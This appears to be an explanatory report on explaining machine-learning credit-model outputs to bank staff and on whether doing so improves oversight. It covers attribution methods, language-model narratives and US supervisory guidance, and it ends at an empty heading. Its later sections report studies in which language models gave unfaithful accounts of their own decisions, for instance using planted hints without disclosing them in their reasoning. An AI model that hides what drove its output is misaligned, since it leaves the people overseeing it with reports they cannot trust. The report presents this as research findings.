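# Explaining machine-learning model outputs to the staff who act on them, and whether it improves oversight

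## Who acts on a model's outputs, and what an explanation is meant to do

Banks use machine-learning models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, a card payment is fraudulent or a transfer is money laundering. A machine-learning model is a calculation whose details a computer works out from past cases. The staff who act on these estimates usually did not help build the model and cannot look inside it. Explaining the model to them means telling them why it gave a particular result, or how it tends to behave, in the hope that they will use it better and catch its mistakes.

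A loan officer reviewing an application for a £6,000 personal loan might see a default probability of 14% and the word "decline" on her screen. Both are model outputs. A model output is anything a model gives its user about one case, such as a score, probability, category, alert or recommendation. The officer can follow the recommendation or, if the bank allows it, depart from it, which is called an override.

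### From past loans to a recommendation

The developers of such a model start with loans the bank made years ago, whose outcomes it already knows. Each record holds what the bank knew on the day of the application (income, existing debts, missed payments, time in the job) and a label showing whether the borrower defaulted. A training algorithm searches for the combination of those facts that best predicts the label. One common technique, gradient boosting, builds a long series of small decision trees and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Developers keep some of the old loans out of the training and check the model's predictions against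 them. A finished model can contain hundreds of trees, and nobody can tell by reading them why one applicant's figure is 14% rather than 8%.

Someone has to set a cut-off before the software can turn a probability into a recommendation, and that is a business decision. Suppose the bank earns £600 when a borrower repays and loses £5,400 when a borrower defaults. If the default probability is p, the expected gain on a loan is 600(1 − p) − 5,400p, which is positive when p is below 600/6,000, or 10%. At 14% the bank expects to lose £240, so the software displays "decline". Yet if the probability is accurate, 86 of every 100 applicants with this score would repay. A cut-off that makes sense for the whole loan book therefore turns away many people who would have repaid, and the officer can't tell from the score which ones they are.

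### Who does what

The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, set out the usual division of labour in the UK in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). Developers design, test and document the model. An owner is accountable for its development, implementation and use. Validators give an independent opinion on whether the model is sound for a particular purpose, so they should take no part in building it and have no stake in its approval. Users rely on the outputs to make business decisions.

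The Prudential Regulation Authority's definition of a user can include people who requested the model and helped to shape it, as well as the model's owner. The loan officer is in a weaker position than these users. From here on, "model user" means only a member of staff who acts on a model's outputs without having built or validated it.

Managers decide much of what a model user can do with an output. They set the cut-off, the number of files to clear each day and the rules on who may override the model. The board and senior management are ultimately responsible. In banking, the supervisor is the public authority that examines the bank from outside, and it does not decide individual loans. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which US bank regulators wrote mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, also gives users and business managers a part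 in improving the model. Users supply practical knowledge and feedback, and managers may question the methods when results surprise them.

In practice, this depends on who has authority. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) draws on interviews with people involved in German lending, where credit checks often work like a traffic light. Green means approval and red means rejection, and front-desk staff can see the scores but have no power to decide in either case. Yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. One adviser recalled customers he knew, parents on parental leave, to whom he would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage until a caseworker found their situation understandable and told him to process the file manually.

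HIIG also found that some staff did not know whether their system ran on fixed rules or AI, and that nobody had an overview of the whole process. The researchers warn that such gaps lead people to accept recommendations uncritically or to question them too much. Most of the systems in use were plain if-then rules, which are far simpler than hundreds of decision trees. Evidently, staff can fail to understand even a simple system because no one has told them how it works.

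### How many firms use AI, and how well they say they know it

The latest official UK figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% were using AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The share was 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit direct comparison. The 86% figure covers far more than credit scoring. Generative AI made up 56% of the reported systems, and operations and IT was the largest area of use.

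Firms report knowing the systems they build much better than the ones they buy. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports from the same survey that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their in-house systems, while 24% claimed it of third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. These products were 39% of all systems but 53% of those that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. Buying in is common elsewhere too. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 63% of industry respondents had internal workflows built on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that a few companies train.

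The Bank of England asked the question differently in its 2024 survey, so the two sets of answers do not show a trend. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. Yet 81% of the firms using AI applied some technique for explaining model outputs, so many evidently had the techniques without feeling that they fully understood their systems.

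All of these are firms' descriptions of themselves, and they don't show how well loan officers understand the models. A bank can truthfully report that it understands a model thoroughly if its data scientists do, even if its branch staff know almost nothing about it.

### Explaining to staff, to customers and to validators

*Managing explanations*, a paper in a series from the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as "the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human". The explanation needed depends on who receives it. A declined applicant wants to know the reason and what would change the decision, and may have a legal right to be told. A validator has to judge whether the model is sound, and has the documentation, the test data and some weeks to do so. The Federal Reserve mentions interpretability measures as a practical way for validators to assess some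 models whose theoretical construction is hard to evaluate.

The loan officer has one file and a few minutes to decide whether to accept the model's output. An explanation that serves the customer may not help her. An applicant can learn from "too many recent credit applications" what to avoid next time, but the officer still won't know whether the model is likely to be mistaken about this applicant.

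She could receive two kinds of explanation. A local explanation covers why the model gave this output for this case. Here, card balances near their limit and a low income raised the probability, and eight years with one employer lowered it. A global explanation covers how the model behaves across cases, including where it tends to fail. It might include a warning that the model overestimates the risk of applicants on parental leave, because low incomes in the old loan records usually lasted.

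Local and global explanations work best together. If the applicant is on parental leave, the local explanation shows the officer that low income pushed the figure up, which seems like a good reason to decline. She has grounds for doubt only if she also has the warning from the global explanation, or knows enough about parental pay to recognize the problem herself. Banks can give staff either kind of explanation through fixed written guidance, such as a manual or a note on how to read a score. They can also set up an explanation team, whose job includes explaining the model to its users and answering their questions.

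### Deciding a case and overseeing a model

Enabling a loan officer to oversee a model is a much larger aim than helping her decide one file. Human oversight means that people are expected to notice a model's errors or harms and have the authority to correct or stop them. To notice them, people often have to look at many cases. The Federal Reserve describes two ways to do this. Outcomes analysis compares outputs with what later happened, and ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as products, clients and markets change. A loan officer sees only her own files and may never learn how the loans ended.

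Oversight also requires authority. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by people with the expertise to question a model, enough independence to stay objective and the standing to bring about changes. That description fits a validator or a senior risk manager better than branch staff. A bank also cannot assume that someone else is monitoring the model. DIGIT reported that in the 2026 UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

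Research has concentrated on individual decisions. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 papers on people making decisions, such as loan approvals, with the help of AI. They excluded studies in which people debug or improve the model. The experiments they collected therefore provide direct evidence about how the officer handles a file, but they provide evidence about oversight only if good decisions on individual files together amount to oversight.

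### A running example: 1,000 applications

Suppose the model gives a recommendation on 1,000 loan applications and gets 100 of them wrong. In some of the 100 it recommends declining applicants who would have repaid, and in the others approving applicants who go on to default. Loan officers see all 1,000 recommendations and do not know which 100 are wrong.

Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An officer over-relies on the model by following any of the 100 wrong recommendations, and under-relies on it by overriding any of the 900 right ones. Staff who follow every recommendation make 100 wrong decisions. An explanation reduces that number only if the recommendations it leads staff to override are mainly the wrong ones. If it simply makes staff more willing to override, it could leave the bank worse off.

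The example is simplified. It treats all errors as equal, although on the figures above a default costs the bank nine times what a good loan earns. It also assumes we know whether rejected applicants would have repaid, which a bank never finds out. And no one could have caught some of the 100. A borrower may default because he lost his job a year after approval, which neither the file nor an explanation of the model would have revealed.

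### The argument for explaining, in four premises

The usual case for explaining outputs to staff is that it makes human oversight effective. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reports what produced the model's output, and it reaches the user.
2. The user understands it.
3. Understanding produces appropriate reliance.
4. Appropriate reliance in single cases amounts to effective oversight of the model.

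Any of these can fail even when the ones before it hold. Faithfulness fails, for example, if the officer's screen gives high card balances as the main reason for the 14% when the applicant's short time at his address raised the figure more. She checks the balances, finds them correct and declines the application without checking how long he has lived there. *Managing explanations* (2025) lists inaccuracy, instability and a susceptibility to misleading results among the limitations of existing explanation techniques. Even an accurate explanation doesn't help the officer if it is in a validation report that branch staff cannot open.

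Now suppose her screen shows an accurate explanation, "card balances: +0.8", but she misreads it as 0.8 of a percentage point and dismisses it as trivial. The figure is in log-odds, a scale on which many credit models add up the contributions of different facts, and an increase of 0.8 multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2.

A colleague reads the same kind of display correctly. He sees that a low income drove the recommendation and knows that the applicant will return from parental leave to full pay in four months. He declines her anyway, because an override needs a written justification and a second signature, and his manager counts the files he closes each day. Understanding can also lead staff to distrust the model too much. An officer who has learned about the parental-leave problem may discount the model's warnings about every applicant with a low income, including the many for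 whom the warning is right.

Finally, staff can rely on a model appropriately while its flaws go unfixed. Suppose the officers at a bank branch correct every wrong decision the model makes about loan applicants on parental leave, but nobody collects their reasons. The same model will keep declining similar applicants on the bank's website, where no member of staff reads the file. Some senior officials have doubts about basing governance on a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves what a system does. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important to retain overall accountability. That accountability lies with people who can change or withdraw a model, which a loan officer cannot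 do even if she handles all her own files correctly.

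## What an explanation of a single output contains

A loan officer's screen could show a default probability of 14% alongside how uncertain that figure is, a short list of reasons, a number for each fact in the application, a change that would have reversed the recommendation, a few similar past borrowers, or a paragraph of prose. These give the officer different information. Some of it may be inaccurate, but even when all of it is accurate, an officer who mistakes one kind for another can reach a wrong conclusion.

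### Probabilities and reason codes

The officer can read a probability as the borrower's chance of default, provided that it is calibrated. Predictions are calibrated when they match actual default rates, so that about 14 in 100 applicants who score 14% default. Developers check this by sorting old cases into bands by predicted probability and comparing each band's average prediction with the share that defaulted.

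A model can rank applicants well and still fail this check. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit model on 32,581 public loan applications. It ranked riskier applicants above safer ones very well, but its probabilities differed from the observed default rates by about 12 percentage points on average, above their limit of 5. They attribute this partly to a training method that distorts the probability scale in order to pick out the rarer defaults. Developers can usually correct the scale by fitting a curve from raw scores to observed default rates, but an officer can't tell from a score whether anyone has done so.

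A bank can also show a range, such as 9% to 21%. It can get one by retraining the model many times on different samples of the old loans and recording how much this applicant's score varies. A narrow range shows only that the estimate is stable, but an officer might take it to mean that the outcome is predictable. An officer might also misread "14%, decline" as a recommendation to decline that has only a 14% chance of being right.

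Reason codes are standard phrases such as "too many recent credit applications". The software ranks the facts by how much they counted against the applicant and looks up a phrase for each of the top few, often four. The list leaves out what counted in the applicant's favour, and it can leave out much else. In Pratama and Tseng's model, the four largest influences on a case carried 72% of the total weight on average.

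The list can also omit a fact that mattered. The same model used each applicant's loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects earlier defaults. With the grade included, the separate record of an earlier default added almost nothing and ranked 16th of 17 in importance. Reason codes from this model would rarely mention an earlier default, even when it had led to the rejection by lowering the grade. Pratama and Tseng point out that such a notice may describe the model accurately and still be misleading about the decision. An officer who sees no mention of a default might reasonably assume that there wasn't one.

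### Shapley values, worked through

A feature is a fact that the model takes in from the application, and a feature attribution gives each one a number for how far it moved the output. The best-known method, SHAP, is among the techniques that UK firms use most, according to *Managing explanations*. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

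Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 40%, and the average for the bank's applicants is 10%. He has high debt and a record of missed payments. The model would give 16% with high debt alone and 22% with missed payments alone. To divide the 30-point rise between the two facts, the method adds them one at a time, in both orders, and averages the rise each one produces.

| Order | High debt adds | Missed payments add |
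|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 6 points (10% to 16%) | 24 points (16% to 40%) |
| Missed payments first | 18 points (22% to 40%) | 12 points (10% to 22%) |
| Average | 12 points | 18 points |

The contributions of 12 and 18 points sum to 30. If the applicant cleared his debt, his score would fall by 18 points, from 40% to 22%, which is what the model gives someone with missed payments alone. For another applicant, with high debt and no missed payments, clearing the debt would lower the score by 6 points, from 16% to 10%. The figure of 12 is the average of these two changes and matches neither. An officer who sees "high debt: +12 points" may well conclude, wrongly, that clearing the debt would cut the first applicant's risk from 40% to 28%.

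The gap arises because debt and missed payments together add more to the score than the sum of their separate effects. Debt alone adds 6 points and missed payments alone add 12, but together they add 30. Shapley values split the extra 12 points equally between them. The 18-point fall from removing the debt is also only a change in the model's score. If the applicant cleared the debt by emptying his savings account, other facts in his file would change too, and his real chance of defaulting might fall by much less than 18 points.

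With more facts the calculation is the same but much longer. For n facts, the contribution of fact j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of facts that leaves out j, and v(S) is the model's average prediction when only the facts in S are fixed at this applicant's values. In the example, S is either empty or contains the missed payments, and each case has weight one half. Twenty-four facts give nearly 17 million sets, so the software usually samples a few orders or exploits the model's structure. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used four random orders for a loan model with 21 facts and still needed about 440 runs of the model for each application.

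To calculate the risk with "high debt alone", the software must replace the applicant's other facts, generally with values from a reference group of past applicants. The officer does not see which group was chosen, but comparing the applicant with approved borrowers gives different contributions than comparing him with everyone who applied. "+12" therefore means 12 points more than for the chosen group.

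### LIME, counterfactuals and similar cases

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates which facts most affect the model's output for applications very similar to this one. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the closest copies most. The officer sees the weights in this sum, which only approximates the model, and may take them for the model's actual workings. Because the copies are randomly altered, a second run on the same application can produce different weights.

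A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the facts that would have reversed the recommendation. *Managing explanations* gives the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received the loan if they had earned £45,000. The software finds such a change by testing altered versions of the application until the output crosses the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 20%, the software would recommend declining the applicant with a 40% risk. Without the high debt he would score 22%, and the software would still recommend declining him. Without the missed payments he would score 16%, so the counterfactual is "approved, if he had not missed payments". He can't act on that, because he has already missed them. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes counterfactuals from actionable recourse, which is limited to changes a person could make. Actionable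 recourse could include cancelling a credit card, but not being five years younger.

A counterfactual is useful to the officer when she doubts the income on file, because it can show whether correcting that figure would change the recommendation. People may misread it as advice, as a promise of approval next time, or as the only route to a different answer. Often many different small changes would change the decision, and the software may display only one.

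Banks can also show her past cases similar to the current one. The software measures how close the applicant is to earlier borrowers, for instance by counting the facts on which they differ, and displays the nearest few with their outcomes. She may mistake these few cases for a reliable estimate of risk. If the true risk is 14%, a set of five similar borrowers will include at least one default about half the time. The set also leaves out applicants whom the bank declined. Many models, including gradient boosting, do not compare the applicant with individual past borrowers. For those models, the similar cases are extra evidence about the applicant and do not explain the output.

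### Whether an attribution can be wrong

Two methods can disagree about a case and both be correct, because they define "contribution" differently. In the worked example, Shapley values give debt 12 points and missed payments 18. A method that credits each fact with the fall in the score when only that fact is removed gives 18 and 24, which sum to 42. A method that credits each fact with the rise it causes on its own gives 6 and 12, which sum to 18. All three describe the same model correctly, but only the Shapley values sum to the 30-point rise.

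Real models show the same kind of disagreement. Pratama and Tseng ranked the facts in their credit model by average importance under SHAP and under LIME. The two top-ten lists shared eight facts, but the order of those eight was only weakly related. Only one fact appeared in both top threes, and LIME's top fact, owning a home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. They averaged SHAP over 100 applicants and LIME over 50, so a little of the difference may come from the samples. Still, a bank that shows staff "the top three reasons" could show very different reasons depending on whether its software uses SHAP or LIME.

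Wilson (2025) calls explanation methods "models of models" in *Explainable AI in Finance*, a report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. She warns that providers may pick whichever method best hides a bias or pleases a regulator. *Managing explanations* adds that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, which makes such a choice hard to challenge.

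Explanations can also be unstable. When Pratama and Tseng changed the inputs to their model by about 1%, its output moved by nearly 8 percentage points on average. A faithful explanation of such a model will be unstable too, because it reflects how the model behaves. They also found that income raised the risk for roughly half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the other half. Some of this variation makes sense, since the effect of income depends on the size of the loan. But an officer who reads in one file that income "increased the risk" can't assume that it did so in the next.

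Faithfulness can still be tested. A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the facts change. A bank that can run its own credit model can check such a prediction by changing a fact and running the model again. Shapley values help with these predictions only if the reader knows what they mean. An officer who reads "+12 points" as the effect of removing the debt will predict 28%, but the model will give 22%.

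### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, institutions should avoid the problem by using models that people can interpret directly. Her argument rests partly on the failures just described. It also rests on the point that an explanation short enough to read can't match a complicated model in every case. If it did, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model.

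Logistic regression, long used in credit scoring, is a readable model. It multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds of default. Each product is that fact's exact contribution, so no second method is needed to estimate it. Decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each fact, are also readable. Even readable models can be hard to follow, though. *Managing explanations* cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, and a logistic regression may have dozens of weights.

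The usual reply is that readable models make more mistakes. Pratama and Tseng tested logistic regression, which is readable, and a complex model on 6,517 applications, of which 1,422 ended in default. Logistic regression missed 473 of the defaults and wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers, while their complex model missed 364 and wrongly flagged 40. If each default costs £5,400 and each lost good customer £600, as in the earlier loan example, logistic regression's extra mistakes cost about £900,000. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found, on a different set of loans, that logistic regression was worse than gradient boosting at telling defaulters from other borrowers.

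That is a serious loss, and it falls partly on the 530 extra good borrowers who would be turned away. But both comparisons use one of the plainest readable models as the benchmark. Neither includes a generalised additive model, which can follow curves that logistic regression misses, so they probably overstate what a bank would give up by choosing the best readable model. Added complexity also brings little benefit beyond some point. Pratama and Tseng's elaborate combination of five models caught only six more defaults than a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees. The gain was about £35,000 at the same invented prices. A bank has reason to ask for such a comparison before accepting a model that its staff will need a second tool to explain.

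### Language models as writers of explanations

Few loan officers want to read a column of signed decimals, so developers have begun using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to turn the attributions into a paragraph. The credit model still makes the prediction, and the language model is only supposed to put the numbers into words.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested how well this works. They trained prediction models on four datasets, including German Credit, which records loan applications from the 1970s. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction. They gave five language models each person's details, the three facts with the largest Shapley values, and whether each of those facts had raised or lowered the risk, and asked for a short narrative. Another language model extracted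 the claims from every narrative so the researchers could compare them with the true values. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

The table gives the share of facts that the narrative correctly described as counting for or against the person.

| Language model | German Credit | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
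| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

The prompt contained the right answer every time. Most of the errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the attributions. In 86% of the errors of direction, the narrative presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, having no checking account surprisingly lowered the predicted risk in the German data, but GPT-4o mini always described it as a problem. Sometimes none of the three facts was unfavourable, and the weaker models made something up, telling students who had never failed a class that their record showed past challenges.

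These errors are particularly bad for oversight. If a credit model treats the lack of a checking account as a good sign, a loan officer should ask why, since the pattern may be a quirk of old data. If the narrative replaces that strange reason with a sensible one, she loses a clue that might have led her to question the model.

The errors also affected some groups more than others. In a dataset of Saudi employees, GPT-4o mini correctly stated the direction of the most important fact's effect for 37% of women and 70% of men. The cause was the model's regular misdescription of one to five years of work experience, which more of the women had, rather than the person's sex as such. The two most faithful language models showed no such gaps in accuracy, so paying for a better model removes much of the problem. A bank that has to generate a paragraph for every application may be reluctant to do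 so.

Pratama and Tseng chose a very small language model for this reason, and they describe a case in which it failed badly. An applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model put his default risk at 94%. The size of the loan was by far the largest influence, but the language model's paragraph left it out. The paragraph attributed the high risk to his age, his income and the purpose of the loan, all of which had slightly lowered the risk according to the attributions. A single case gives no rate of failure, but it does show that careful instructions are not enough, because the prompt had told the language model to stick to the facts supplied. Pratama and Tseng recommend that software check each paragraph before anyone sees it. The software would confirm that the paragraph names only facts from the supplied list, correctly states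 whether each one raised or lowered the risk, and includes the largest influence. If the paragraph failed, the software would use a fixed template instead.

### When the language model does not get the ranking

Geng and colleagues distinguished repeating an explanation from working one out. They trained a logistic regression and a gradient boosting model on 39,239 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, and drew 500 test loans for each, split equally between correct and incorrect predictions of default and repayment. They also used the language models GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

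In the first test, the prompt listed the facts in order of importance, and the language model only had to copy them in that order. It made one error in 3,000 outputs, changing "past 2 years" to "past 2 months". The test involved no prose and no statements about direction, which is where the narratives in the German Credit test went wrong.

In the second test, the language models received the borrower's details and the predicted probability but no ranking, and had to name the four most important of 24 facts. Four facts picked at random would include about 17% of the true top four on average. The language models identified between 6% and 20% of the top four for the logistic regression and between 10% and 23% for gradient boosting. With two worked examples in the prompt, the results ranged from 18% to 52%.

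The test is a little harsh because the 24 facts include near-duplicates, such as loan grade and loan sub-grade, so a language model could name the right idea and still score a miss. But the low scores make sense, because a language model that sees only the borrower's details has no access to the credit model's calculations and can only draw on what usually matters in lending. Geng and colleagues conclude that language models can restate attributions but should not replace the methods that produce them. Bank staff who paste a case into a chatbot and ask why the credit model declined it will get a fluent answer that may have little to do with the credit model.

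### A language model's account of its own decision

A language model can also make the credit decision itself and then explain it. There is some evidence that a model is better placed to explain its own output than another model's.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to answer yes-or-no questions about people described in datasets on income, bank marketing, health and other subjects, and to explain each answer. They then took a similar person from the same data, who differed in at most two facts, and had other language models predict what the first would answer. The predictors did this once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reports the real criteria, it should improve the predictions. The measure is

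gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. The gain for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Each model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger ones. This suggests that the explanations contain information an outsider could not have guessed.

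However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. For most of the larger models, the share was about 6% to 9%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. An officer reading a single explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the misleading ones.

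Results in finance are weaker, though they come from small models. AlMarri and colleagues had four models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licences. They also asked each model whether a given fact would push its prediction up, down or neither way, and compared the answers with Shapley values. The best model's answers matched for 57% of the facts on average, compared with 33% for guessing. The models predicted poorly, and they were asked about each fact's general effect rather than its effect in a particular case, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a leading model would explain a single decision.

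A language model's explanation may also leave out what influenced its output. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions and checked whether models that used the hints disclosed them in their written reasoning. The disclosure rate was usually below 20%. A bank could face a similar problem if a note in the file, such as a colleague's opinion of the applicant, changed the decision without appearing in the stated reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking a language model for an explanation can make its predictions worse.

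Developers can try to train models to explain their decisions better. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, tuned a small language model on US mortgage applications so that it wrote its reasoning and explanation before its decision. It scored 0.90 and GPT-5 scored 0.73 on a 0-to-1 measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and loan professionals rated its explanations above those of the untuned model. But the training rewarded correct decisions, and the professionals judged whether the explanations were relevant and appropriate, so an explanation could do well on both and still name facts that did not drive the decision.

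Looking inside a language model is not yet enough to explain its output. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped an AI system predict if a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over simply reading the conversation. Making the edit did work. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts, which showed that the names had caused it. A bank could test a stated reason for a loan decision in the same way, by changing the fact in question and running the case again several times. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation, with 5 to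 15 such experiments, at one to two dollars.

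## What law and bank supervisors expect staff to be told

Regulators mostly let banks choose among the many ways to explain a model's output, but the law is firmer about explanations to customers. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a declined applicant to the specific reasons for the decision. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect them. Neither law gives a similar right to the loan officer who handled the file. What the officer learns about the model depends on rules that regulators wrote for the bank as an institution.

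Rules on what staff must be told can be more or less demanding. Suppose a bank knows that its model overestimates the risk of applicants on parental leave. If a rule requires the bank only to supply this information, a note on the intranet is enough. A stricter rule would require officers to understand the note well enough to recognise such an applicant. A rule could also require evidence that officers who have the note make better decisions. Regulators in the US, the EU, the UK and Canada mostly ask banks to supply the information and often ask that staff understand it, but they rarely ask banks to show that either improved a decision.

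### The American guidance of 2011

For fifteen years the main American text was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It applied to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowances for size and complexity. Supervisors used it to assess how banks managed their models, although such guidance is not law.

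The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) treated misuse as one of the two main sources of model risk, alongside errors in the model itself. It warned that even a sound model can do damage if people apply it to cases it was not built for, so decision makers need to understand its limitations. It said reports used for business decisions should be "clear and comprehensible" and take into account that decision makers and modellers often have different backgrounds and may interpret the same contents differently. For example, an officer might mistake log-odds for percentage points.

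The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted users to be told about a model's problems. If the data behind a model did not represent the bank's own customers, the bank should track the mismatch so that users knew about it. If the bank could not fully validate a model before using it, it should disclose that in its reports to users. Business users should receive validators' findings along with a plan for fixing the faults. If developers claimed that a model erred on the side of caution, they should measure by how much and tell the users. The agencies warned that too much caution can lead users to discount the outputs. For example, an officer who suspects that the developers have padded every score may treat a 14% as if it were 10%, without any information on her screen to check her guess against.

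The agencies noted that users won't catch every problem, because they tend to challenge only the parts of a model that affect their own results and are less likely to dispute an output that benefits them. A loan officer with a sales target has much more reason to question a "decline" than an "approve", even though a wrongly approved loan can cost the bank far more than a wrongly declined one.

### Overrides as a test of decisions

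The part of the 2011 guidance that came closest to testing staff decisions covered overrides. Banks were supposed to evaluate why users departed from a model and track the results. The agencies took frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model probably needed revision.

The number of overrides means little unless their results are also known. Suppose a model makes 100 wrong recommendations on 1,000 applications, and officers override 60 of the 1,000. At that 6% override rate, total errors fall from 100 to 80 if 40 of the overridden recommendations were wrong, but rise to 120 if only 20 were.

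A bank can measure part of this. When an officer approves someone the model would have declined, the bank eventually learns whether that borrower repaid. On the earlier figures, where a good loan earns £600 and a default costs £5,400, 30 such loans with two defaults earn the bank £6,000, and 30 with five defaults lose it £12,000. Thirty loans are too few to judge one officer by. If the true default rate were 10%, the break-even point, a group of 30 would still produce five or more defaults about one time in six. The bank would have to pool overrides from many officers, and it would never learn whether the applicants they declined against the model's advice would have repaid. Unlike a training certificate, though, such a record is direct evidence of whether staff improve on the model.

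### What the 2026 guidance kept and dropped

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance on model risk, SR 26-2. It is meant mainly for larger banks and sets no enforceable standards. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices.

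The agencies kept the idea that users should know a model's weaknesses. They write, "Effective model use depends on a clear understanding of a model's limitations," but do not specify who needs this understanding or how a bank would check that they have it. They add that users benefit from understanding and communicating the limitations, and from supplementing the model's outputs with other analysis. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, sound practice includes informing "relevant stakeholders" of its limitations.

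The Federal Reserve's new attachment, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, omits the earlier passages on overrides and on making reports comprehensible to decision makers. The agencies also dropped their advice that documentation should let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates. They kept outcomes analysis, but comparing outputs with later results tests only the model, so a bank could do it correctly and still not learn whether its officers' overrides helped.

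The guidance on purchased models has also changed. In 2011 the agencies wanted vendors to state clearly where using their products might cause problems. In the new text, the agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, and they make the bank responsible for understanding the product. That will be difficult for American banks if they know as little about purchased systems as many UK firms do.

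Banks may well keep their old practices, and the new guidance does not discourage clear reports. But a manager who wants money to redesign a confusing score screen can no longer cite a sentence from supervisory guidance to support the request. Examiners are also less likely to raise the matter. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the two agencies have adopted standards that focus examiners on material financial risks rather than on process and documentation. Examiners may therefore not criticize a confusing manual until it contributes to serious losses.

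The guidance also leaves gaps in its scope. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, although the German interviews showed that staff can misunderstand those too. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can act by themselves), because the agencies consider both too new and fast-changing. If a bank scores loans with a gradient boosting model and then uses a language model to turn the score's attributions into a paragraph, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model. The officer reads that paragraph, and weaker language models often get the reasons wrong.

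The Federal Reserve and the other agencies expect banks to set controls for tools outside the guidance through their own risk management. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly argues that banks still have to deal with the risks of generative AI, even though regulators have indicated that it is moving too fast for definitive guidance.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

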